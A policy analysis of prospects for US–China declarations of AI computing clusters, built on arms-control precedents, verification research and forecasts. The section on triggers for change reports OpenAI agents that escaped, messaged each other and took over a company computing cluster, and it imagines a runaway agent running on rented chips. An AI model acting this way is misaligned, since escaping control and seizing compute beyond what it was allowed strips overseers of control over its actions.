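Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare both the past year's activity and their plans. Declarations of past activity are due within 90 days of the end of the year, and plans for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals are due at least 60 days before the year begins, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Governments file national totals as well as entries for individual plants. For Schedule 3 plants, they give output only in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, which hide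 exact capacity.

In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the country has declared more industrial facilities and received more inspections than any other member. By the end of 2024, inspectors had made 701 visits, 508 of them to civilian plants. Beijing presents these numbers as an achievement, which suggests that it does not object to foreign inspectors on principle.

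But China also benefits from the treaty, which obliges Japan to pay for destroying the chemical weapons its troops left in China after the Second World War. By the end of 2024, China had declared 153,677 of these weapons, and 118,620 had been destroyed, according to the OPCW. An AI registry would offer Beijing no comparable benefit unless negotiators added one.

The United States declared its stockpile of chemical weapons, and inspectors verified the destruction of the last of them in July 2023. This is the strongest counterexample to the skeptic's claim, but in 1985 Congress had already ordered the army to destroy most of those weapons, so the United States was mostly declaring weapons it had decided to give up.

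The declarations contain many errors. When one country ships a listed chemical to another, both are supposed to report it. In the declarations for 2023, 807 shipments were above the reporting threshold, and the OPCW found discrepancies in 567 (70%) of them. About a quarter of the governments that reported on past activities missed the deadline. Most of this looks like poor bookkeeping, since the 200 industry inspections in 2024 recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for unresolved doubts about compliance. If the owner's and the tenant's governments were both asked to report a rented cluster to an AI registry, there would probably be many honest mismatches too, and it could be hard to pick out a dishonest report among them.

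A false declaration can go years without being fully corrected, as Syria's did. Between 2014 and the end of 2024, OPCW staff raised 26 issues with Syria's declaration and resolved seven. The government amended the declaration 20 times, adding a weapons production facility and four research sites that it had left out.

### How the treaty and American law protect secrets

A government can classify the information it submits, and the level of protection depends on that classification, according to OPCW's *Section M* (2008). Under OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, staff may see confidential material only if they need it, and inspectors must take as little of it as possible away from a site. Agreements for individual plants specify which areas inspectors may enter, according to rules reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

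The OPCW follows its secrecy rules even when the information is already known. Eight countries have declared chemical weapons stockpiles, but the organization's reports name only seven. The eighth, widely known to be South Korea, asked not to be named and appears as "a State Party".

These rules were not enough for the US Senate. In April 1997 it approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions that Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, said covered "virtually every issue of interest and concern". Opponents such as Spring, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, had argued that ratification could only make the country less secure. Several of the conditions in the resolution of the U.S. Senate (1997) would probably reappear in any debate on AI clusters:

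- No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory.
- If an owner refuses entry, the government must get a warrant. A routine inspection needs an administrative warrant. A challenge inspection, which another member requests because it suspects a violation, needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause.
- If an OPCW employee leaks American business secrets and causes losses, the United States must withhold half of its contribution unless the organization lifts the employee's immunity or the president certifies that the injured party is satisfied.
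- American intelligence may go to the OPCW only after officials have removed anything that could reveal its sources.
- The president had to certify that the treaty did not require the United States to weaken its export controls.

The last condition matters most for AI. The Senate added it to keep chemical declarations from becoming an argument for selling chemicals to suspect countries, and China joined the treaty anyway. Americans who want to keep the controls on AI chips could cite this as proof that declarations and export controls can coexist. China could answer that it has far more to lose from the chip controls than from the chemical controls.

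The Senate also accepted imperfect verification. Its resolution mentions the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" in their ability to monitor compliance. In response, senators demanded regular briefings and an annual report on each country, but they did not withhold consent until the agencies were more confident.

Congress added further protections in the 1998 law that implements the treaty. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, an FBI agent accompanies inspectors at most sites. Staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not come along, so a company that admits treaty inspectors doesn't risk an unrelated fine. Inspectors may not look at prices, finances, personnel records or research data unless the treaty requires it.

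The most far-reaching exception, in the U.S. Code, lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection may threaten national security. The treaty gives members no such right. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticized Congress for trying to weaken the verification system that the United States had spent more than two decades creating. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the exception has not been tested on one.

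The main American chemical trade association also helped the treaty win ratification. It supported the treaty partly because member countries may not trade certain chemicals with countries that stay out. It also helped that neither government had to ratify first. China's legislature had approved the treaty in December 1996, but China and the United States deposited their ratifications on the same day, April 25, 1997. The two countries were then treated unequally for a while, since the United States did not declare its chemical industry until 2000.

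### Biological research

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange annual returns, known as confidence-building measures, to reduce mistrust. The returns cover high-containment laboratories, biodefense programs, vaccine plants, unusual disease outbreaks and past weapons work. The United States and China both file returns, though many other members don't.

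Nobody checks the returns, and a government can leave things out. In September 2001, reporters revealed secret biodefense projects that the United States had left out of its returns. The omission didn't break any enforceable rule. This lack of enforcement is part of why the returns are easy to accept, but it is also why they do little to reassure other governments.

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have made declarations compulsory and sent inspectors to some of the declared sites. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001 (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained the rejection in a speech, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

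Mahley's main argument was that nobody could compile a complete list of relevant biological sites. Ingredients for chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so plants that handle them need recognizable equipment, and the economics of production keep the number of plants small. An inspector who found an undeclared plant would have reason to be suspicious. By contrast, almost any sizable biological facility could do weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant sites, and said they often opened, closed or moved. Any list would have covered an almost random selection of them, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of that selection.

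He also thought inspections would do harm. A plant's overall capacity reveals the size of its owner's market, and even the layout of its equipment can reveal why the plant is efficient. If a company used the protocol's rules to hide these things, a competitor or hostile government could claim that it had something worse to hide. By Mahley's account, the United States also had the largest biodefense program of any country at the talks, and so the most military secrets to protect.

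Not everyone accepted this reasoning. James Leonard, a former US disarmament ambassador, had told a House hearing two weeks earlier that completing the protocol, despite its flaws, would improve American security, according to the introduction to Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision a huge mistake. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have reached an impasse even without the American rejection. Export controls were one source of trouble, and Mahley quoted another delegation's demand that members dissolve their separate export control regimes once the protocol took effect.

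China still calls for a binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention with effective verification. Its position is more open to verification than the American one, but China risks little by holding it while the United States blocks the protocol. China would likewise risk little by endorsing AI inspections that the Trump administration was certain to refuse.

### Nuclear facilities of their own choosing

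Most members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA. The treaty doesn't impose this duty on the five countries it recognizes as nuclear powers, but all five have voluntarily offered to accept IAEA safeguards. For 2024, the IAEA reported only on material in "selected facilities" in those countries.

The United States offered the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) access to all its civilian nuclear facilities except those with direct significance for national security, and the agency chooses which to inspect. China chooses which facilities to include on the list it gives the agency. The American offer dates from 1967, when Japan and West Germany complained that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. President Johnson promised to open American civilian plants to the same inspections to persuade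 other countries to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This was a small concession because it excluded the weapons program.

These offers show that both governments will let an international body's inspectors into advanced industrial sites. But each government chooses which sites to declare, so the inspectors can confirm that material at a chosen reactor remained in civilian use but learn nothing about the plants that make warheads.

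### The arms register and Taiwan

Since 1992 the United Nations has kept a voluntary register of international sales of major weapons. Governments report imports and exports of seven types, including tanks, combat aircraft, warships and missiles, according to the Arms Control Association. The UN only invites them to report weapons they already own or make for themselves, the Acronym Institute says. The UN doesn't inspect anything, but it publishes the reports, so anyone can compare the seller's entry with the buyer's.

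China reported to the Arms Register each year until the United States began listing its arms sales to Taiwan. In November 1998 China withdrew and vowed to stay out until the United States stopped, according to *China pulls out of Arms Register over Taiwan* (Deen, 1998). The United States reported 355 weapons exports to Taiwan for that year, according to the Arms Control Association. China returned in 2007, and *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Jiang Yu's Remarks on China's Participation* (2007) gave the reason that the United States had ended the practice. China also promised to report its military spending every year.

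China said it left because another country's report listed Taiwan among the buyers, which seemed to treat the island as a state. It did not cite having to reveal its own sales as a reason.

An AI registry would run into the same dispute over Taiwan's status sooner, because tracking new chips from the factory would require records from TSMC in Taiwan. China might leave if Taiwan filed them under its own name, but if nobody filed them, the registry would lose its best source on new chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency works around the dispute by inspecting Taiwan's reactors under a decades-old agreement that involves the United States, and by calling the island "Taiwan, China" in its reports.

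### What acceptance depended on

| Case | What governments declare | Who could check | What was exempt | Why they accepted or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | Sites, activities, plans and national totals | OPCW inspectors | Unrelated secrets and, under US law, any site the president withholds | Shared ban, recognizable plants, trade benefits |
| Biological returns | Laboratories, biodefense, outbreaks | Nobody | Whatever a government omits | No inspections or penalties |
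| Biological protocol | Selected sites (never took effect) | International inspectors | Some biodefense and business data | Washington saw high risks and little benefit |
| Nuclear safeguards | Civilian facilities on offer | IAEA inspectors | Weapons programs | Each government chose what to offer |
| Arms register | Imports and exports | Trading partners, by comparing reports | Holdings and domestic production | Little new information, no inspectors |

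Every arrangement that both governments accepted has generous exemptions, but exemptions alone can't explain why they accepted. The United States rejected the draft biological protocol, which also had exemptions and, as Mahley acknowledged, included several protections the United States had demanded.

Reciprocal duties seem to matter less than expected, since neither country made its nuclear offer conditional on the other opening an equal number of sites. Reciprocity mattered more in the chemical treaty, which lets inspectors visit thousands of plants whose owners never volunteered.

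Declarations were also easier to make when other countries already knew much of what was being declared. Power reactors and large chemical plants are hard to conceal, and a country that buys tanks knows who sold them. Declaring these plants and sales therefore reveals little, and omitting them is risky. Neither is true of biological laboratories, which was the core of Mahley's case against the protocol.

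Low military value is probably the best predictor of what the two countries will declare. Neither government has agreed to let an international body inspect a military program it meant to keep. The American chemical stockpile was once militarily important, but Washington had already decided to destroy it. But we can't cleanly separate these explanations with only five cases, because the sites with low military value were often also the easiest to recognize and to exempt from anything embarrassing.

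### Whether AI clusters resemble chemical plants

By Mahley's test, the largest AI clusters belong with chemical plants. Analysts can recognize them from above, and they are far fewer than the 5,000 or more plants the OPCW already handles. An analyst who found a 200-megawatt data center missing from a country's list would have good reason to ask about it. Clusters of 16 H100s are much more like biological laboratories, because they fit in ordinary buildings, change hands easily and may number in the tens of thousands. A registry limited to large clusters could therefore follow the chemical model, but including very small ones would invite the objections that defeated the biological protocol.

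The commercial stakes are higher than in most of the chemical industry. Mahley worried that capacity figures would reveal a company's market, and an AI company's chip count is a capacity figure. Declaring chip counts in broad ranges, as is done for Schedule 3 plants, would help. Inspection is a harder problem than declaration. A visitor to a chemical plant might notice a useful pipe layout but could hardly take everything of value, whereas a thief who got into the right server could copy a finished AI model.

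AI companies would also have less reason to volunteer than chemical companies did. American chemical companies stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. American AI companies would lose nothing comparable by staying out of a registry, and Chinese ones would gain little by joining unless membership gave them better access to chips.

The chemical analogy is weakest for military uses of AI. Chemical weapons are illegal under the treaty, so no member can openly claim a right to keep a secret chemical weapons plant. No treaty bans military AI in general, and both governments intend to use it. Negotiators would probably have to exempt military clusters, as the nuclear powers exempt their weapons programs. But the same chips can switch between civilian and military work within a day. If the exemption depended on use, either government could take a cluster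 off the list by signing a military contract with its owner. An exemption limited to sites that the armed forces own would be harder to abuse, but both militaries would dislike it because the computing they rent would stay on the list.

The American national security exception would cause a similar problem. A president has little reason to refuse inspectors at a pesticide factory. But officials in both countries treat leading AI companies as strategic assets, so either government could plausibly refuse inspections at every cluster large enough to matter. Such an exception would weaken simple declarations less than inspections, because each side could still compare the other's largest entries with satellite images.

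Clusters also grow much faster than chemical plants. An annual return that arrives 90 days after the end of the year would describe some sites as they were 15 months earlier. Advance declarations like those in the chemical treaty would partly fix this, since governments could also report the capacity they expect to add. American companies would resist, because their expansion plans are among the things competitors most want to know.

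## When declarations might be accepted and which steps could come first

The United States and China could list their largest clusters with existing methods. Methods for checking what the chips are doing would take years of further research, and that research can't determine when either government will want an agreement. Some timelines cover only the research, so an expert who says AI rules could be verifiable within a few years isn't predicting that governments will sign them.

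### When checking could work

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart estimated how long research on verification methods would take. The table gives their figures for ways of learning where AI chips are.

| Method | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visit declared data centers and count chips | None |
| Owners register their chips and report each sale | Under a year |
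| Technicians add a secure location device to existing chips | Two to three years |
| Chipmakers build secure location reporting into new chips | At least two years, then over a year to replace older chips |

Scher and Thiergart thought most other methods would need years of research before anyone could use them. They also assumed that the world's major powers badly wanted an agreement, with political will like that of the United States after the September 11 attacks. The estimate for a chip registry depends heavily on that assumption. Governments in a hurry might set up a registry in under a year, but the US Commerce Department never completed a simpler domestic reporting rule, though it had nearly 15 months to do so.

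In 2025, Harack and colleagues assessed which kinds of agreement states could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. They judged that states could not yet verify rules about the computations in data centers, but could after five years. States would first have to install special verification hardware and build a data center that both sides trusted, where they could check sensitive work without exposing it. The researchers judged that states could not yet verify agreements on detecting and responding to AI emergencies either, and might be able to by then. They thought states could already share knowledge about AI risks if the state providing it could tolerate the risk of misuse.

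Declaring clusters is more like sharing knowledge than accepting a rule about computations, because the main danger is what the recipient does with the list. By that reasoning, states could declare their large sites now. A verified limit on training would not be possible until about 2030, and then only if serious work had begun in 2025.

So far the work is on a small scale. The engineering firm Amodo is attaching monitoring equipment to the network of a single rack of Nvidia H200s so that it can rerun some of the rack's work and compare the results, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The startup Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the methods and publishes the failures as well as the successes. A skeptical government would want this kind of evidence, but a few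 racks are much smaller than a data center with 100,000 chips.

### When governments might agree

Asia Society published its analysis between Trump's executive order of June 2026 and the September summit. It expects a process of at least one to two years to produce several loosely connected arrangements instead of one treaty. These might include contacts between technical bodies, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures, starting with cyberattacks and biological misuse, but Asia Society does not list hardware declarations among them.

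The analysis attributes the problem to an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models have little power, and the officials with power can't test them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most testing experience but no control over which models companies release. In April 2026, the White House pushed out the center's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the center to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. China's closest equivalent is a network of existing institutes, and the network itself doesn't test models.

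Asia Society thinks this gap is also the main reason the Geneva channel did not survive the 2025 change of administration, since generalist diplomats and White House staff had run it. That is plausible, but the effect of staffing is hard to separate from that of politics, because the Trump administration discarded much of Biden's AI policy and might have dropped a better-staffed channel too.

The gap should be less of a problem for cluster declarations, because counting chips takes less expertise than judging whether a model is dangerous. The Commerce Department has already surveyed American companies, and China's National Development and Reform Commission plans the country's computing infrastructure. Each agency could list its country's largest clusters if its leaders ordered it to. But Commerce also enforces the chip export controls, so Beijing would worry about giving it data.

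Forecasts also offer evidence on timing, though the available ones concern broader agreements. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, 144 forecasters put the chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 at 9%. That was in June 2026, before the July incident at OpenAI and the announcement of the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

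Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) is closer to the subject, because it covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". In July 2025 the forecast was 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. Six months earlier, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave 35% by 2030 and 59% by 2035, from only 19 forecasters. This may be the same question under an earlier title. Either the forecast nearly halved in six months or two groups gave very different answers to almost the same question, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

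Forecasters are more optimistic about new institutions. In July 2026, 86 forecasters put the chance of a new international AI safety organization with at least three G7 members before 2029 at 35%, according to Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*. But such an organization might not include China or receive any declarations.

A binding duty to declare clusters would presumably require a treaty on monitoring AI development. Such a duty should therefore be less likely than a monitoring treaty, because some monitoring treaties would not cover clusters. The United States and China could exchange figures privately without a treaty, so that step could come sooner.

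The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 362 people, mostly its own members, between April 30 and June 16, 2026. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that more than 80% expected international AI governance in 2035 to be closer to fragmented than to coherent. Asked to suppose that a binding global framework had emerged, more respondents chose a US–China agreement as the route to it than any other, which doesn't show that they expected such an agreement. The sample is also a poor guide to Chinese thinking, since 84% of respondents were based in North America and only 3% in East Asia and the Pacific.

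### What might change minds

A serious accident is the most popular answer to when the two countries might accept declarations. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* overstates the survey's result when it says that more than 70% of respondents called such an accident the most likely trigger for change. According to the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents rated how much each of seven events would shift their forecasts if it happened within three years. They did not say which event was most likely to happen or to produce an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

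The idea can be tested against break-ins by OpenAI's agents, which the company disclosed about five weeks after the survey closed. The agents had exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages and taken over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. According to IFP, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute later reported similar but less serious incidents.

Within about two months of the incident, Washington and Beijing had agreed to set up an incident channel, although *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* also mentions weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation. The incident made both governments readier to warn each other about accidents but had no visible effect on their secrecy about hardware. Neither offered to disclose anything about its clusters, and in November the United States tightened its chip controls and Trump again spoke against regulation from abroad.

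One reason may be that a list of clusters would not have helped. The agents escaped from a well-known American company, and nobody needed a registry to find its data centers. Two nuclear cases suggest that governments respond to the particular failure that has been exposed. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, they adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, but it did not require anyone to declare more facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside its declared nuclear sites. IAEA members then drew up terms for much broader declarations, which the agency's board approved in 1997.

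An AI accident would be more likely to lead to cluster declarations if it involved hardware that nobody could find, for example if a runaway agent kept operating on rented chips in an unknown data center. Even then, agreement could still take years. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency took six years to approve the Model Additional Protocol, which expanded what states declare about their nuclear activities.

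A narrower gap between the two countries is a less promising trigger for declarations, because the gap in models is already small. IFP put the American lead at about eight months, and in June, Metaculus forecasters expected it to be only about two months in January 2027 on each of three measures. The small gap has not led Washington to offer Beijing mutual transparency. The gap in chips matters more for declarations and is likely to last. Metaculus forecasters expected the United States to hold about 63% of the world's AI computing performance in January 2028, not far below Epoch AI's current estimate of 72%. If China did catch up, American officials would have more reason to seek limits, but China's nuclear record suggests that it would not become more open.

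Limits on training would be more attractive if verification methods were proven to work. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of checking missiles widened the range of possible agreements near the end of the Cold War. Better tools would do less to make declarations attractive, since inspectors can already check them.

A new leader can change a country's position faster than new tools can. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and by September 1986 the Soviet Union had accepted on-site inspections of military exercises, which it had long resisted. Trump's term ends in January 2029. China's leadership may not change until later, since Xi could receive another term at the Communist Party congress due in 2027. A change of leader can also undo progress, as happened when the Geneva channel ended. American officials would therefore be wise to leave any new arrangement with agencies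 that will still exist in 2029.

### A possible sequence

The table lists six smaller steps that governments could take before accepting a binding duty. "Inference" marks a step, or a use of one, that nobody is known to have proposed and that is based only on evidence of what each government objects to.

| Step | Who has proposed it | Sign that it had worked |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions and units | China wants common computing standards. Using them for declarations is an inference | Both governments calculate nearly the same figure for one well-known site |
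| A working incident channel | Both governments, in September 2026 | One warns the other before the incident is in the news |
| Parallel publication of totals | Inference | Both update their figures a year later, counted the same way |
| Private exchange of totals | MIRI's staged plan has a fuller exchange that includes locations. Starting with totals is an inference | One side questions a figure and the other explains or corrects it |
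| Trial visit to one volunteered site | Inference, from a nuclear precedent | Both agree to a second visit, at a site the visitors choose |
| Confidential declarations to a body | MIRI and several other groups | The body questions an omission and the state amends its declaration |

Agreeing on **definitions** would take little more than the time of some technical staff, and neither side would have to reveal any clusters. But they could disagree about how to measure a cluster's size. Nvidia's H20, for example, performs only about 15% as many operations per second as an H100, but its faster memory makes it better at serving users than you would expect from that figure. A Chinese cluster of H20s would therefore look larger under a unit that gave weight to memory than under one based on operations alone. Each government might insist on the unit that suited it.

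IFP suggests that the two countries develop shared guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research, and notes that American and Chinese companies both signed a set of safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. The same work could include definitions of hardware. But agreeing on definitions would prove only that officials can finish a technical text together. China led the five recognized nuclear powers in writing a glossary of nuclear terms, which they published in 2015, but China still doesn't disclose how many warheads it has.

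The **incident channel** would be harder to accept, since using it means admitting a failure to a rival. In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander suggested a similar step, a possible commitment to make contact between scheduled meetings when something urgent happened. Using the channel would show that each government was willing to share bad news, though not that it would share data about hardware. The gap between expertise and authority could stop the channel from working, because someone in each government has to decide which incidents are serious enough to report.

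A drill would be a useful early test, though this is also an inference. Each government could try to reach the operators of all its largest clusters and tell the other only how long it took. A government that needed several days would learn that its inventory was poor, without disclosing what was in it.

**Publishing national totals** in parallel would be a small change for China, which has already released a national figure for its AI computing power. The United States would have to collect the data first or publish an official estimate. The chip registry that IFP wants the Commerce Department to build could supply much of the data. The administration's dislike of compulsory reporting or China's reluctance to count smuggled chips could prevent publication. The totals would prove little in the first year, because each government could choose what to leave out. Regular updates would be more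 informative, since outside analysts could compare the growth in each total with estimates of chip sales.

A **private exchange** makes sense only if it contains something the public figures don't, such as totals divided by cluster size. This is the first step at which disclosure would harm each side's interests. China would be helping American officials judge their export controls, and the United States would be showing how much of its computing power was concentrated at a few sites. A leak or a new round of sanctions could end the exchange. If both governments continued it after a dispute over chips, that would be better evidence of their intentions than any of the earlier steps. The earlier steps don't require either side to reveal the sizes of its clusters, so their success would be weak evidence that a binding duty to declare was coming.

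The Joint Verification Experiment, which Amodo cites as a model for AI, is an encouraging precedent for the **trial visit**. In August 1988, Soviet scientists used their own equipment to measure a nuclear explosion at the American test site in Nevada, and the next month American scientists did the same in Soviet Kazakhstan. In 1974 the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but they disagreed about how to check compliance. After the experiment they negotiated new verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. The visits settled a technical dispute about a limit both sides had already accepted, whereas no agreed limit exists for AI.

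The host of a visit to an AI data center would mainly worry about theft and tampering. It could reduce both risks by choosing a site with no secret models and letting visitors count chips without touching them. The verifiable pilot data center that IFP wants to build would be a suitable American site, although IFP does not propose inviting Chinese inspectors. China would probably choose a site with only Huawei chips to avoid discussing how it got American ones. Security agencies in either country could veto a visit. A successful visit would show that inspectors can confirm a chip count without taking secrets, but it would reveal nothing about the sites that neither country volunteered.

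**Confidential declarations to an international body** would be the most demanding step. The body would need staff, secure storage and legal authority, and the United States would probably need a new law to make companies report. Setting up a new institution also takes time. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in 1953, and the IAEA began work in 1957. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons started work in 1997, four years after governments began signing its treaty. China's World AI Cooperation Organization went from proposal to signature in one year, but it requires much less of its members. If Washington and Beijing decided in 2028 to create a registry, it might not receive its first declarations until after 2030.
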